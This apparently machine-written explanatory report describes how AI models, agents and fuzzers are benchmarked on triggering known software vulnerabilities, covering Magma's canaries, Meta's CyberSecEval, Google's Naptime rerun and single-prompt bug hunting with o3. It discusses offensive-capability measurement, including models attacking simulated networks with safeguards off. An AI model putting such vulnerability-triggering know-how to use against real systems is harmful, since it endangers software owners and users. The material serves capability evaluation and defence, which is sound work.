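# Measuring whether AI models can trigger software vulnerabilities: single prompts, agents and fuzzers on Magma and similar benchmarks

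## What it means to trigger a vulnerability, and which tools try

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to steal data, crash a service or take over a machine. To test bug-finding tools, researchers sometimes put a flaw that developers have already fixed back into a program and see whether a tool can produce an input that triggers it. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) did this with 118 bugs in seven widely used open-source programs to compare fuzzers, which run software on very many automatically varied inputs to find failures. Researchers now give the same bugs to AI language models and count how many each model triggers.

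Papers usually identify a vulnerability by its CVE, an entry in a public catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue has one record for each vulnerability, so that security workers in different organisations know they are discussing the same issue. Many researchers also use "CVE" loosely for the vulnerability itself. An input that triggers a vulnerability is also called a proof of concept (PoC) or proof of vulnerability (PoV).

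### A toy program with one bug

A hypothetical picture viewer shows a caption under each picture. The picture file stores the caption's length in one byte, followed by the text. The viewer sets aside 16 bytes of memory for the text, reads the length byte, and copies that many bytes into the space. The programmer expected short captions and wrote no check on the length. If a file gives a length of 200, the viewer copies 200 bytes into the 16-byte space, and the last 184 overwrite whatever data is next to it in memory.

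This is a buffer overflow, the textbook example of a memory-safety bug. In a memory-safety bug, a program reads or writes memory it should not be using at that moment. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory-safety bugs make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

If a picture has no caption, the program never runs the faulty copying line. If the caption is "Sunset", the line runs and copies six letters without doing any damage. That file reaches the bug but doesn't trigger it, because triggering it requires a caption length above 16. Hazimeh and colleagues make the same distinction, and Magma records the two events separately with a canary, a small check beside each bug. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that three fuzzers, run for 24 hours on an updated version of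 the benchmark, reached 77 of its 127 bugs but triggered only 43.

*PBFuzz* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as solving two sets of constraints, one for reaching the faulty code and one for triggering the fault there. Either can be the hard part. Suppose the picture format ends with a checksum, a number computed from all the other bytes, and the viewer rejects any file whose checksum does not match. A tool that changes only the length byte would then fail, because the viewer would reject the file before reading the caption. In other programs, ordinary files routinely reach the faulty line, but only a rare combination of values triggers the fault.

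An input can also trigger a bug without anyone noticing. A length of 17 writes one byte too many, and if that byte overwrites nothing important, the viewer shows the picture as usual.

### Sanitizers, harnesses and seeds

Sanitizers are tools, usually part of the compiler, designed to catch silent failures of this kind. They insert extra checks around risky operations such as writes to memory. If a check fails while the program is running, the program stops and prints an error report. With AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, the 17-byte caption would stop the viewer at once. Sanitizers miss some bugs. Hazimeh and colleagues point out that a bug that slowly exhausts memory may show up only much later, as a timeout, and that nobody can recognise a merely wrong answer without a specification of the right one. Benchmarks that rely on sanitizers therefore lean towards bugs that misuse memory.

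The toy viewer opens a window and waits for a user to pick a file, so it is unsuitable for automated testing. Testers instead write a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it directly to the code under test. According to the documentation for *libFuzzer*, the LLVM compiler project's fuzzing tool, a harness should tolerate any input (empty, huge or malformed), run fast and behave the same way every time. The harness also limits which bugs a tool can find. If it loads pictures but skips captions, no tool can trigger the toy bug through it. Magma's developers call their harnesses "drivers". Many papers on AI agents use "harness" to mean the software around the model, for which this report uses a different term below.

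Seeds are valid starting inputs, in this case a handful of small pictures. According to LLVM, its fuzzer can run without seeds, but less efficiently when the code expects complex, structured data. Seeds matter a good deal when comparing tools, because if one has a caption, every tool that receives it starts with an input that reaches the bug.

### How fuzzers search

Fuzzing has been a named technique since around 1990. *Fuzz testing*, a guide from Google's Fuchsia operating-system project, traces it to Barton Miller, who noticed how many Unix programs crashed when he sent them remote commands during a thunderstorm. He and his students then found inputs that crashed more than a quarter of the common Unix utilities they examined. But purely random data tends to fail a program's first validity check, so most modern fuzzers use some kind of feedback.

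A coverage-guided fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random (flipping bits, inserting bytes, splicing two files together), runs the harness on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If the new input ran code that no earlier input had run, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. It repeats this loop, often thousands of times a second. An example from LLVM is a function that fails only if the first three bytes are three particular characters. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16.8 million tries (256 × 256 × 256). But the function checks the characters one at a time, so a correct first byte runs a new line and the fuzzer keeps that input. It can then find the remaining bytes one by one, with roughly 256 possibilities for each. Coverage is less useful in the picture viewer, where captions of six and of 200 bytes run the same lines of code. Once the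 fuzzer has reached that bug, coverage gives it little help in triggering it.

A directed fuzzer is also given a place in the code to aim for. According to *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* (2024), the fuzzer usually computes how far each seed's execution stays from the target and generates more variants of the seeds that come closer. AFLGo, an influential early example, measures distance along maps of the calls between functions and the possible paths between blocks of code. Of the 42 directed fuzzers in the survey *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020), 13 follow AFLGo's scheme. However, distance only guides the fuzzer to reach the target. It falls to zero when the copying line runs, whatever the value of the length byte. This fits the observation by Zeng and colleagues that directed fuzzers struggle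 to produce triggering inputs and sometimes do worse than coverage-guided ones.

### One prompt, or many steps

A language model can read the viewer's source code and work out that any length above 16 overflows the space, an inference that neither kind of fuzzer makes. How useful this is depends on the set-up.

In one-shot prompting, a researcher puts a description of the bug and some of the relevant code into a single fixed prompt, and the model answers with an input or a short script that writes one. The model has no tools and gets no feedback. For the picture viewer, it would have to get every byte of the file format right from the code in the prompt. If it overlooked the checksum, the viewer would reject the file and the model would not be told.

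An agent is the same kind of model run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one that searches the source code or runs the program. Ordinary software then executes the command and adds the output to the text the model continues from. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) allows 300 turns per bug, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one tool call. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an agent submits a candidate input, receives the exit code and the program's output, and can revise and resubmit. In the picture viewer example, an agent could see that its input was rejected, find the checksum routine, write a few lines of code to compute the right value, and try again.

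A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, feedback and workflow. Changing it can change the result even when the model stays the same. Lee and Brumley ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of browser-engine bugs, first in a plain scaffold common to all models and then in OpenAI's own command-line tool. On one bug, the model only redirected the program's execution in the plain scaffold, but it ran code of its choice in OpenAI's tool. Coaching messages sent mid-run helped some models and hurt others.

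Zeng and colleagues found that models often got distracted when given all the possibly relevant code in one prompt. They also found that feedback alone was not enough, because models that learned only whether an attempt had worked frequently stayed stuck on a wrong theory of the bug. Models are also slower than fuzzers and imprecise at arithmetic. In Zeng and colleagues' own system, the agent writes a small input generator, which conventional software then runs over many values, so the distinction between agents and fuzzers is not sharp.

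### Where triggering sits in an attack

Offensive security work roughly consists of finding a bug, triggering it, exploiting it, and then using the exploit to attack a network. Many benchmarks remove most of the search by giving the tool the bug's location or the kind of mistake to look for. The tool still has to produce an input that triggers the bug.

Exploiting a bug takes much more than causing a crash. The 184 stray bytes in the picture viewer would probably just crash it, whereas an attacker wants to control what the program does next, despite defences meant to prevent that. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is "reproducible or reachable", not whether an attacker could do harm with it. Lee and Brumley divide the path to an exploit into five tiers,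 and triggering is the second from the bottom, just above running the faulty code. In their tests, the publicly available models of May 2026 routinely triggered crashes but almost never reached the top tier. *ExploitGym* (2026) deliberately separates the stages by giving the agent a triggering input at the start of each task, which the agent must turn into a working exploit.

*CyberBinGym* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 22 tasks for which at least one of three agents produced an exploit. The Codex agent produced an exploit on 20 of them and only a crash on the other two. Claude produced an exploit on six and only a crash on 13, while Kimi produced no exploits and crashed 17. Because tasks were included only if at least one agent had exploited them, these figures don't measure overall success rates. They do show that agents that can usually produce a crash can differ widely in how often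 they produce an exploit.

Attacking an organisation takes still more steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack, which begins with reconnaissance and ends with the attacker's objective. Exploitation is the fourth stage. Some models can now carry out long attacks from start to finish, at least in simulation. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Models can therefore do more than trigger known bugs, but a model that triggers many of them may still lack the skills needed for the later stages of an attack.

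### Why evaluators count triggered bugs

Evaluators like this stage partly because they can check it by running a program. Wang and colleagues run each submitted input on the software from before and after the fix, with sanitizers on. The input must crash the old version but not the fixed one. A plausible explanation of the bug gets no credit. Exploits can be harder to score. *ExploitGym* uses a second AI agent to judge whether an exploit relied on the intended vulnerability or an easier one nearby.

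Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports, and much longer when no usable triggering input was available.

Much of that work is defensive. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) places the triggering input between a vulnerability's discovery and its repair. A maintainer who receives a bug report can use the input to confirm that the flaw exists, run it again to see whether the patch works, and keep it as a test in case the bug comes back. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some inputs still crashed patched software, which showed that the patches were incomplete. Attackers use the same skill when they study published patches to work out what was wrong, then attack systems whose owners have not yet updated.

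The number of bugs a model triggers depends on its capability, but also on the choice of bugs and harnesses, the hints in the prompt, the scaffold and the time limit. Changing any of these conditions can change the count for the same model. Comparisons with fuzzers are harder still, because a fuzzer may get a full day of computing time and no description of the bug, while an agent gets a description and half an hour.

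## How Magma establishes that a bug was triggered

Before Magma, researchers often compared fuzzers by running them on the same program and counting the crashes, which can overstate how many bugs each fuzzer found. In the picture viewer, any caption length from 17 to 255 overflows the 16-byte space, so with AddressSanitizer on, a fuzzer could collect 239 different crashing files that all trigger the same bug.

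Researchers try to merge such duplicates, usually by comparing the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash or the code that each input ran. Hazimeh and colleagues argued in 2020 that neither method reliably finds the root cause. Without a sanitizer, one long caption might crash the viewer immediately, while another damages memory and causes a crash a second later, when an unrelated routine uses that memory. The same bug would then look like two. An expert can identify such duplicates by hand, but that takes time and knowledge of the program.

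Crash counts also miss bugs that don't cause crashes. One of Magma's bugs means that libpng, a library that reads PNG images, can give two different sizes for the same colour table. The bug has a CVE, but it breaks no memory rule, so a sanitizer does not detect it.

The alternative is to test fuzzers on programs whose bugs the evaluators already know, which researchers call having ground truth. Some earlier benchmarks had it, but their bugs were artificial or few. LAVA-M contains 2,265 artificial bugs, all of one simple kind, in four small utilities. One utility has 94% of them, and only about 5% of its code does the utility's own work because so much of it exists only to support the bugs. Two existing collections of real bugs averaged between one and two per program, while the first version of Magma averaged almost 17.

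### Putting an old bug back

*In the Magma chamber* (Riom, Houy and colleagues, 2025) describes vulnerability benchmarks' reliance on old software releases as a common problem. An old release contains the bug of interest, but also every other bug that developers have fixed since. If a fuzzer triggers one of those other bugs and the evaluators have no check for it, they cannot identify it.

Magma's developers start from a recent release of a program, in which the known bugs are already fixed, and put chosen bugs back in. They call this forward-porting. For each bug, they work out which changes in the original fix closed it and undo those changes. This can be complicated, because an update may fix several bugs at once, or a bug may take several updates to fix. About a third of the original bugs had fixes that spanned more than one block of code, function or module.

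The porter then works out when the fault occurs, writes that condition as a true-or-false expression, and places a canary containing it just before the faulty code. Much of the necessary information is written in prose in the comments and discussions attached to bug reports, which was one reason the developers rejected automatic porting in 2020. According to HexHive, the research group at the Swiss university EPFL that maintains Magma, two bachelor's students without security experience added over 60 bugs in a semester, at less than 1.8 hours per bug.

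Forward-porting produces a version of the library that nobody ever released, and its newer code may prevent the old bug from ever causing a fault. HexHive does not check for this when it inserts a bug, because writing a triggering input by hand would take too long. It collects triggering inputs afterwards, from public bug reports and fuzzers' runs.

### A canary in the picture viewer

In the toy program, the canary would be one extra line directly before the line that copies the caption. It passes a bug number and the value of "length > 16" to a recorder. Each time the program gets to the canary, the recorder adds one to the bug's "reached" count, and if the expression is true, it also adds one to the "triggered" count. After the viewer opens a file with the caption "Sunset", the reached count is one and the triggered count is zero. After a second file with a 17-byte caption, they are two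 and one, whether or not the viewer crashes. A separate program reads the counts at intervals (every five seconds in the 2020 experiments), so Magma also gives approximate times for when the bug was reached and triggered.

Magma's developers wrote the canary so that the program runs the same instructions whether the condition is true or false. An ordinary if-statement would add a separate branch for long captions, which would give a coverage-guided fuzzer guidance that the original program lacks.

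This hides the trigger condition from most fuzzers, but a tool that reads source code can find it there in plain text. Zeng and colleagues took the conditions from Magma's canaries and gave them to their agent as part of the task. The agent didn't have to identify the conditions, but it still had to work out how to satisfy each one with a real file.

Magma stops recording once an input has triggered its first bug, because Hazimeh and colleagues regard everything after that fault as unreliable. For example, if the seventeenth byte of a caption overwrites the picture's stored width with zero and the viewer later divides by the width, a canary guarding the division would record a second bug, even though the width in the file was valid. The rule also means that an input that triggers an easy bug gets no credit for a harder one later in the run, even if the two are unrelated. This can happen because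 Magma normally inserts all of a library's bugs together.

The canary's result is also reliable only if the input reached it through the original program. HexHive warns that T-Fuzz, a fuzzer that removes checks from a program to get deeper into it, can produce false results because it may meet the canary's condition with data that the intact program would have rejected earlier. An agent that can edit the program or write its own harness could produce the same kind of false result, so evaluators need to rerun its input on the original build.

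### Reached, triggered and detected

Magma's third measure is whether the tool detected the fault. A fuzzer usually saves an input only if the program crashes or hangs, so it may trigger a silent bug and discard the input. To measure detection, evaluators first run the fuzzer in a mode where the canary crashes the program as soon as its condition is true, so that the fuzzer also saves inputs that trigger silent bugs. They then replay the saved inputs on a build without that mode, with AddressSanitizer on, and check which ones produce an error report.

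The three records can differ widely. When Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers for 24 hours, ten times each, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. They triggered only three bugs the first time they reached them. Every fuzzer reached one bug in the cryptography library OpenSSL in about ten seconds but took up to 20 hours, on average, to trigger it. A measure based on code coverage would have counted the faulty line as covered after ten seconds.

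A bug can count as triggered even when it could not crash the program. HexHive explains that the canary's condition comes from the developers' fix, and that fixes are often stricter than they need to be. Suppose the viewer's programmer fixes the bug by rejecting every caption of 16 bytes or more, to be safe. If a porter copies that rule into the canary, a 16-byte caption will count as triggering the bug, although it fits the space exactly. In other cases, later changes to the library stop the fault from causing a crash further on.

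A bug counts as "triggered" on Magma when the program reaches a state that the developers' fix was meant to rule out. This is a weaker result than the crash that Wang and colleagues require in CyberGym, and it is very little evidence that an attacker could exploit the bug. But Magma's test also counts bugs that a crash-based test would miss.

### Why the totals differ

Magma has had three main versions. Version 1.2, released in 2021, added two libraries and brought the total to 138 bugs. *DIG* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the version 1.2 bug count for each library, and the table below compares these with the original counts.

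| Library | Main input | Bugs in version 1.0 | Bugs in version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpng | PNG pictures | 7 | 7 |
| libtiff | TIFF pictures | 14 | 14 |
| libxml2 | XML documents | 18 | 17 |
| poppler | PDF documents | 22 | 22 |
| OpenSSL | cryptographic data | 21 | 20 |
| SQLite | database queries | 20 | 20 |
| PHP | scripts, JSON and picture metadata | 16 | 16 |
| libsndfile | audio files | none | 18 |
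| Lua | scripts | none | 4 |
| Total | | 118 | 138 |

In 2025 the maintainers updated all nine libraries to recent releases. Hazimeh and colleagues write in their 2026 retrospective that 57 of the 138 bugs no longer applied by then because the code around them had changed. The maintainers restored most of them and retired 11, leaving 127 in version 1.3. They also found 246 newer CVEs in the same libraries, but the new version apparently includes none of these, since 138 minus 11 is 127.

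Most papers on AI agents still start from 138 bugs, probably partly because HexHive tells users to install version 1.2.1 in its *getting started* guide. Zeng and colleagues describe the set as 129 CVEs and 9 other security bugs, while Bao and colleagues call all 138 CVEs. The figure of 135 comes from an experiment in the same paper that tested whether a language model could write a bug's trigger condition from the patch that fixed it. They left out two libpng bugs and one libxml2 bug because the CVE labels were missing or wrong. They use all 138 when they count triggered bugs.

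Although the two papers share their first two authors, they give different counts of bugs without a CVE, nine in one and at most three in the other. The effect on percentages is modest (50 triggered bugs would be 39% of 129 and 36% of 138), but it is large enough to change the ranking of tools with similar scores, so anyone comparing results across papers should check the denominator.

A wrong CVE label can hurt a language model's results more than a fuzzer's, because fuzzers don't use the label. If the model's prompt includes the public description of the wrong CVE, the model would search for a different bug.

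### Bugs that a tool may be unable to trigger

Even a perfect tool would almost certainly trigger fewer than all 138 of Magma's bugs. In 2020, Hazimeh and colleagues had triggering inputs for only 54 of the original 118 bugs, and they wrote that they could confidently measure a fuzzer's performance only on those bugs. The rest might have been very hard or impossible to trigger.

Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Maintaining Magma* describes a later summer project in which an EPFL student looked for proof that each bug was reproducible and removed the bugs that could not be shown to be. Magma 1.3 also has a mode for building a shared collection of inputs that trigger the bugs. Such a collection would make the benchmark more trustworthy for fuzzers, but publishing the inputs is a problem when testing language models, which may have trained on them.

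A bug can go untriggered because the harness never reaches the code that contains it. Each library in version 1.2 has between one and five harnesses, so Zeng and colleagues counted pairs of a bug and a harness, 361 in all. They used static analysis, which examines a program's code without executing it, to see which functions can call which others. It found no route from the harness to the bug in 83 pairs, and they tested their agent on the other 278. The number of bugs that no harness can reach must be smaller than 83, because the same bug can appear in several pairs. The team describes the analysis as imprecise, and it ran out of time on several OpenSSL pairs.

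The paper lists six bugs, five in PHP and one in OpenSSL, as unreachable by any tool through the harnesses Magma chose. Its agent triggered all six, but only by switching to another harness or writing a new one. The claim looks doubtful for one of the PHP bugs, because the paper's own timings show a competing fuzzer reaching it in nine seconds. If the claim is correct for the other five, every earlier evaluation that used the standard harnesses penalized fuzzers for missing bugs they could not reach.

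Even when several harnesses work, the choice between them can affect how soon a fuzzer triggers a bug. In the 2020 experiments, two harnesses for libtiff, a general-purpose command-line program and one written for fuzzing, both reached a certain bug fairly quickly, but every fuzzer triggered it sooner through the one written for fuzzing. Bao and colleagues add that some of the bugs are missing from the programs Magma builds, because its build settings leave out the code that contains them.

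The canaries contain mistakes too. Bao and colleagues compared each one with the condition their language model had written, checked the disagreements by hand, and concluded that four of Magma's conditions were wrong: two in libsndfile, one in libtiff and one in PHP. The judgement is theirs alone, but one error is simply a comparison that points the wrong way. In the picture viewer, this would be like writing "length < 16" in the canary, so that "Sunset" would count as triggering the bug and a caption of 200 bytes would not. Every fuzzer that Zeng and colleagues compared got credit for the affected bug within a minute, as one would expect if ordinary files satisfied the faulty condition. However, fuzzers trigger some genuine bugs just as fast.

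Zeng and colleagues also found that the seeds supplied with Magma already reach 60 bugs. When a fuzzer starts from those seeds, these bugs test almost entirely how well it triggers them, and its time to reach them is uninformative.

Nobody has established how many of the 138 bugs in Magma 1.2 can be triggered. Bao and colleagues list 84 that at least one of 13 tools triggered, including those that needed a different harness, so the maximum is probably between about 84 and a little under 138. Each of the other 54 could be impossible to trigger or only difficult. A tool that triggered 70 bugs would score 51% of the nominal total but 83% of the bugs that any of the 13 tools triggered. Impossible bugs don't distort a ranking if every tool faces the same ones under the same conditions. But because of them, it would be wrong to treat the share of bugs a model misses as the share of real vulnerabilities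 beyond its ability.

### The software Magma covers

All the programs in Magma are in C or C++, because the canaries are written in C. The recorder does not support multithreaded programs. HexHive does not restrict the type of bug. The original 118 bugs fall into 11 categories of weakness. A few are logical errors like the one in libpng, but most are the memory and arithmetic errors typical of C and C++. The porters favoured recent reports and reports marked critical, so the bugs are not a random sample even of those found in these nine libraries.

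The libraries vary widely in size. Bao and colleagues counted 21,000 lines of code in Lua and 1.6 million in PHP. But nearly all of the libraries read a single file or piece of text in a format with extensive public documentation, such as PDF, PNG or SQL. This probably helps language models. Zeng and colleagues found that their agent relied mainly on existing knowledge of a format when it wrote code to generate test files. It would not have that advantage with a company's private file format, or with a network service that fails only after a particular exchange of messages. Magma also has no web applications, where many serious flaws involve missing permission checks and no memory corruption.

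## Early single-prompt tests, and what changed when one was repeated with tools

Researchers first tested language models on software flaws with single prompts, and the models mostly scored badly. Those results date from 2023 and 2024, and the models are now several generations old. Newer ones routinely triggered crashes in Lee and Brumley's browser tests. The early tests are still useful because two teams gave the same model the same tasks in different ways and got very different scores.

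### Recognising Magma's bugs

In *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Magma's bugs to test whether models could recognise a flaw in code they were shown, without running any code or writing an input. Their benchmark, VulBench, has 100 bugs from Magma, 247 from three other collections of real-world code, and 108 small programs from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed software. The team worked out what was wrong with each Magma function from its patch and canary. They showed the code to 16 models and asked whether it was vulnerable and, separately, what type of flaw it had. Each prompt included two or five worked examples.

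The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags). GPT-4's best F1 for the yes-or-no question was 0.48 on the contest programs and 0.19 on the real-world code, which included Magma. In the run that scored 0.19, it flagged 12% of the vulnerable functions, and about half of its flags were correct. The best F1 for naming the type of flaw was 0.16.

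The smallest Llama 2 model had an F1 score of 0.59 on the real-world yes-or-no question, three times GPT-4's score. But it flagged almost every function, including 89% of the vulnerable ones. Its precision was 46%, and another model that flagged nearly everything had a precision of 45%, which suggests that a little under half of the functions were vulnerable. If so, a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score about 0.62, higher than any of the 16 models. GPT-4's precision of 50% was also hardly better than chance. The low F1 scores therefore show that the models were poor at this task, but the scores are nearly useless for ranking the models.

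The task was difficult partly because a single function often doesn't contain enough information to judge it. But when Gao and colleagues added related functions to the Magma prompts, the scores barely changed. They suspected that the extra code, most of it harmless, distracted the models.

Recognising a flaw is a different task from triggering it. In the picture viewer, a model could answer "buffer overflow" after reading only the line that copies the caption, without working out the file format or the checksum. A fuzzer can trigger a bug by chance, without recognising flawed code.

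A model can also label a bug correctly but misidentify its cause. GPT-4 correctly answered "buffer overflow" for a function in tcpdump, a network-monitoring program, but said the cause was an incorrect number in one of the function's calls. The maintainers left that number unchanged and fixed the bug by adding a length check. GPT-4's answer was right for the classification task, but an input based on its explanation might well have failed to trigger the bug.

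### Meta's test programs

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, required models to produce working inputs. The test programs were about 100 lines each, and software generated most of them at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. Each generated program had a known working input that the model did not see.

Two groups of tests involved memory errors. In the first, the buffer-overflow tests, the model had to write past the end of a buffer and change a neighbouring number to a value in a given range. In the picture viewer, this would be like using a long caption to set the stored picture width to a particular value. The model got half a point for changing the number at all and a full point for changing it to a value in the range. Half a point corresponds roughly to triggering the bug, while a full point requires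 some of the control that an exploit needs. The second group, which later papers call "advanced memory corruption", covered a wider variety of bugs, and the model got either one point or nothing.

The model saw the whole source file and had to reply with a single string in a fixed data format. It could not write out its reasoning first, although the overflow tests required it to work out the exact length of an input. The evaluators then ran the compiled program on the answer to score it, according to Meta's *Vulnerability Exploitation* documentation. Bhatt and colleagues asked each question several times and averaged the results, so the scores describe a typical answer rather than the best of several.

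In Meta's score file, *exploit tests*, GPT-4 Turbo had the best buffer-overflow score, 0.05, and the next-best model had 0.02. Mistral Small led on advanced memory corruption with 0.24, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence, but expected the ability to grow as models got better at coding.

### The same tests with tools

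Two months later, in June, Glazunov and Brand (2024) published a rerun of Meta's memory tests. They work at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. They thought the original set-up was unrealistically hard, because no human expert would be expected to name a crashing input after one reading, without notes or a chance to try it. They warned that such a test could fail to detect a real advance in what models can do.

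Their agent framework, Naptime, follows five principles. The model should have room to reason at length. It should be able to run the program and correct near misses. It should have tools like those human researchers use, such as a debugger and a way to run short scripts for exact calculations. Software should check every proposed solution. Finally, the model should make several independent attempts, because Glazunov and Brand found that it was very inefficient at pursuing several theories within a single attempt.

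The best scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption. Later papers often repeat these figures without giving the test conditions. For example, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) attributes both rises to agent design.

Both high scores come from GPT-4 Turbo, which had up to 20 attempts per task, each of up to 16 steps, and needed only one to succeed. On buffer overflows, it already scored 1.00 with ten attempts. The single-prompt score for buffer overflows also came from GPT-4 Turbo, but the 0.24 for memory corruption came from Mistral Small. Glazunov and Brand give no results for Mistral Small because they could not get the Mistral models to work reliably as agents. GPT-4 Turbo's own score on memory corruption rose from 0.16 to 0.76.

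They also reran the single prompt themselves, with the same models and the same numbers of attempts. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Test | Single prompt, 1 attempt | Single prompt, 20 attempts | Agent, 1 attempt | Agent, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, with AddressSanitizer | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
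| The same, after removal of a shortcut | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

### How much of the rise came from tools

On buffer overflows, most of the rise came from the agent set-up. A single agent attempt scored 0.71, compared with 0.20 for 20 single prompts, and further attempts raised the score to 1.00. The single prompts never fully solved a task. They earned only half points, each for an input whose length happened to fall within a four-byte range, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off around 0.50 however often they repeated the prompt. The GPT models earned more of these half points than Google's Gemini models because their guesses varied more.

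The evidence that tools help is weaker for memory corruption. Adding AddressSanitizer to the test programs doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-prompt score from 0.16 to 0.32, with no change to the model or the prompt. Some of its original answers had probably damaged memory without causing a visible crash. A single agent attempt scored 0.36, only 0.04 higher. The agent's advantage was larger with 20 attempts, which scored 0.76, compared with 0.42 for 20 single prompts.

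Some of those successes didn't involve the intended bugs. Some generated programs contained a routine that deliberately stopped the program when it met an unexpected character, and the test counted this as a crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed this routine and reran the tests, the agent's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Magma's canaries prevent this kind of mistake. The routine may also help explain why Mistral Small had beaten stronger models in Meta's results.

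With the same model, the same sanitizer, 20 attempts each and no shortcut, the score on memory corruption rose from 0.32 to 0.55, which is less than half of the published gain.

Even this comparison favours the agent, because each of its attempts can take up to 16 steps, while a single prompt gets one response. One agent attempt is closer in effort to 20 single prompts, and both scored 0.32 on the corrected tests. The single-prompt score had stopped improving by the tenth attempt, but the agent's score rose to 0.51 after ten attempts and 0.55 after 20.

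Besides adding tools, Naptime let the model write out its reasoning, which Meta's prompt did not. Glazunov and Brand did not test the parts of their system separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the debugger, the feedback or the written reasoning. There is some evidence that elaborate tools are unnecessary. On a different set of hacking puzzles, an earlier system with special interactive tools had solved 72 out of 100, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reports that a simpler agent solved nearly all of them.

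The benefit also depended on the model. With 20 attempts at the buffer-overflow tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 0.02 with single prompts to 0.99 as an agent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to chain the necessary tool calls. The prompt's wording also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 as an agent, and 0.72 once the prompt mentioned that the task involved a vulnerability.

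### Newer models and larger programs

Newer models cannot explain the rise in buffer-overflow results, because GPT-4 Turbo was tested both times. But a test later in 2024 showed how much a newer model could improve results when the set-up stayed the same. *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024) used a version of the Nginx web server with 14 bugs added by the organisers of a US government competition. Each model was given the vulnerable files, the harness and the type of error to cause. If an input failed, the model was given the program's output, wrote a critique of its attempt and tried again, with up to eight attempts in total. It had no debugger and could not run commands.

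GPT-4o triggered three of the 14 bugs and o1-preview triggered 11. On the first try, before any feedback, GPT-4o triggered two and o1-preview triggered five, so the later tries added one bug for GPT-4o and six for o1-preview. Ristea and colleagues did not test repeated tries without feedback, so some of those six may have come from luck rather than feedback. The exact numbers mean little because the test covered only 14 bugs in one program, but a gap of eight is hard to dismiss.

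OpenAI designed o1 to reason for longer before it answers, and it took about a minute and a half per input, compared with 18 seconds for GPT-4o. Naptime's first principle, giving the model room to reason, was in effect built into o1, so a single-prompt test of such a model is much less restrictive than Meta's test was.

The small size of Meta's programs probably explains some of the perfect score on buffer overflows. Each program fits easily into a prompt, always contains a bug, and receives the input directly. Glazunov and Brand wrote that much of security research consists of finding the right place to look in a large system, which these tests leave out, and that models still needed substantial progress before they could affect a researcher's daily work. Finding out whether the gap between single-prompt and agent results also exists on real libraries requires tests like the later comparison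 of one model on Magma.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (August 2024) acknowledges that Naptime had improved on the company's single-prompt scores and says that Meta planned to explore tools and agents. It also states that real-world vulnerability research requires multi-step reasoning with feedback from analysis tools, and that this was beyond the language models of the time.

### A single prompt, repeated a hundred times

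In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025), a security researcher, describes finding a serious new vulnerability with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without giving it any tools. He had been examining the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had already found one bug there by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory that it has released. He wanted to know whether o3 could find the same bug.

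Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and told it to look for use-after-free bugs, then ran the same prompt 100 times. It found the bug in eight runs, reported nothing in 66, and produced 28 false reports. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in three runs out of 100 and Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan had made sure the code included everything needed to understand the bug, which he could do only because he already knew what the bug was.

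He then tried a more realistic version, with about 12,000 lines and no such selection. The success rate for the known bug fell to one run in 100. But the other reports included a description of a real, similar bug that he had not known about. Finding it required reasoning about how several connections to the server share data, and Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding a bug of that kind. Some of o3's reports on the first bug also pointed out that the obvious repair, which Heelan himself had proposed, was insufficient.

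So plain prompting can succeed on real software if the model is good enough and someone repeats the prompt often enough. But it produced only about one true report for every 50 false ones. An expert also had to choose the code, name the type of bug and read the reports, and Heelan doubted he would have read them all closely enough to notice o3's better fix.

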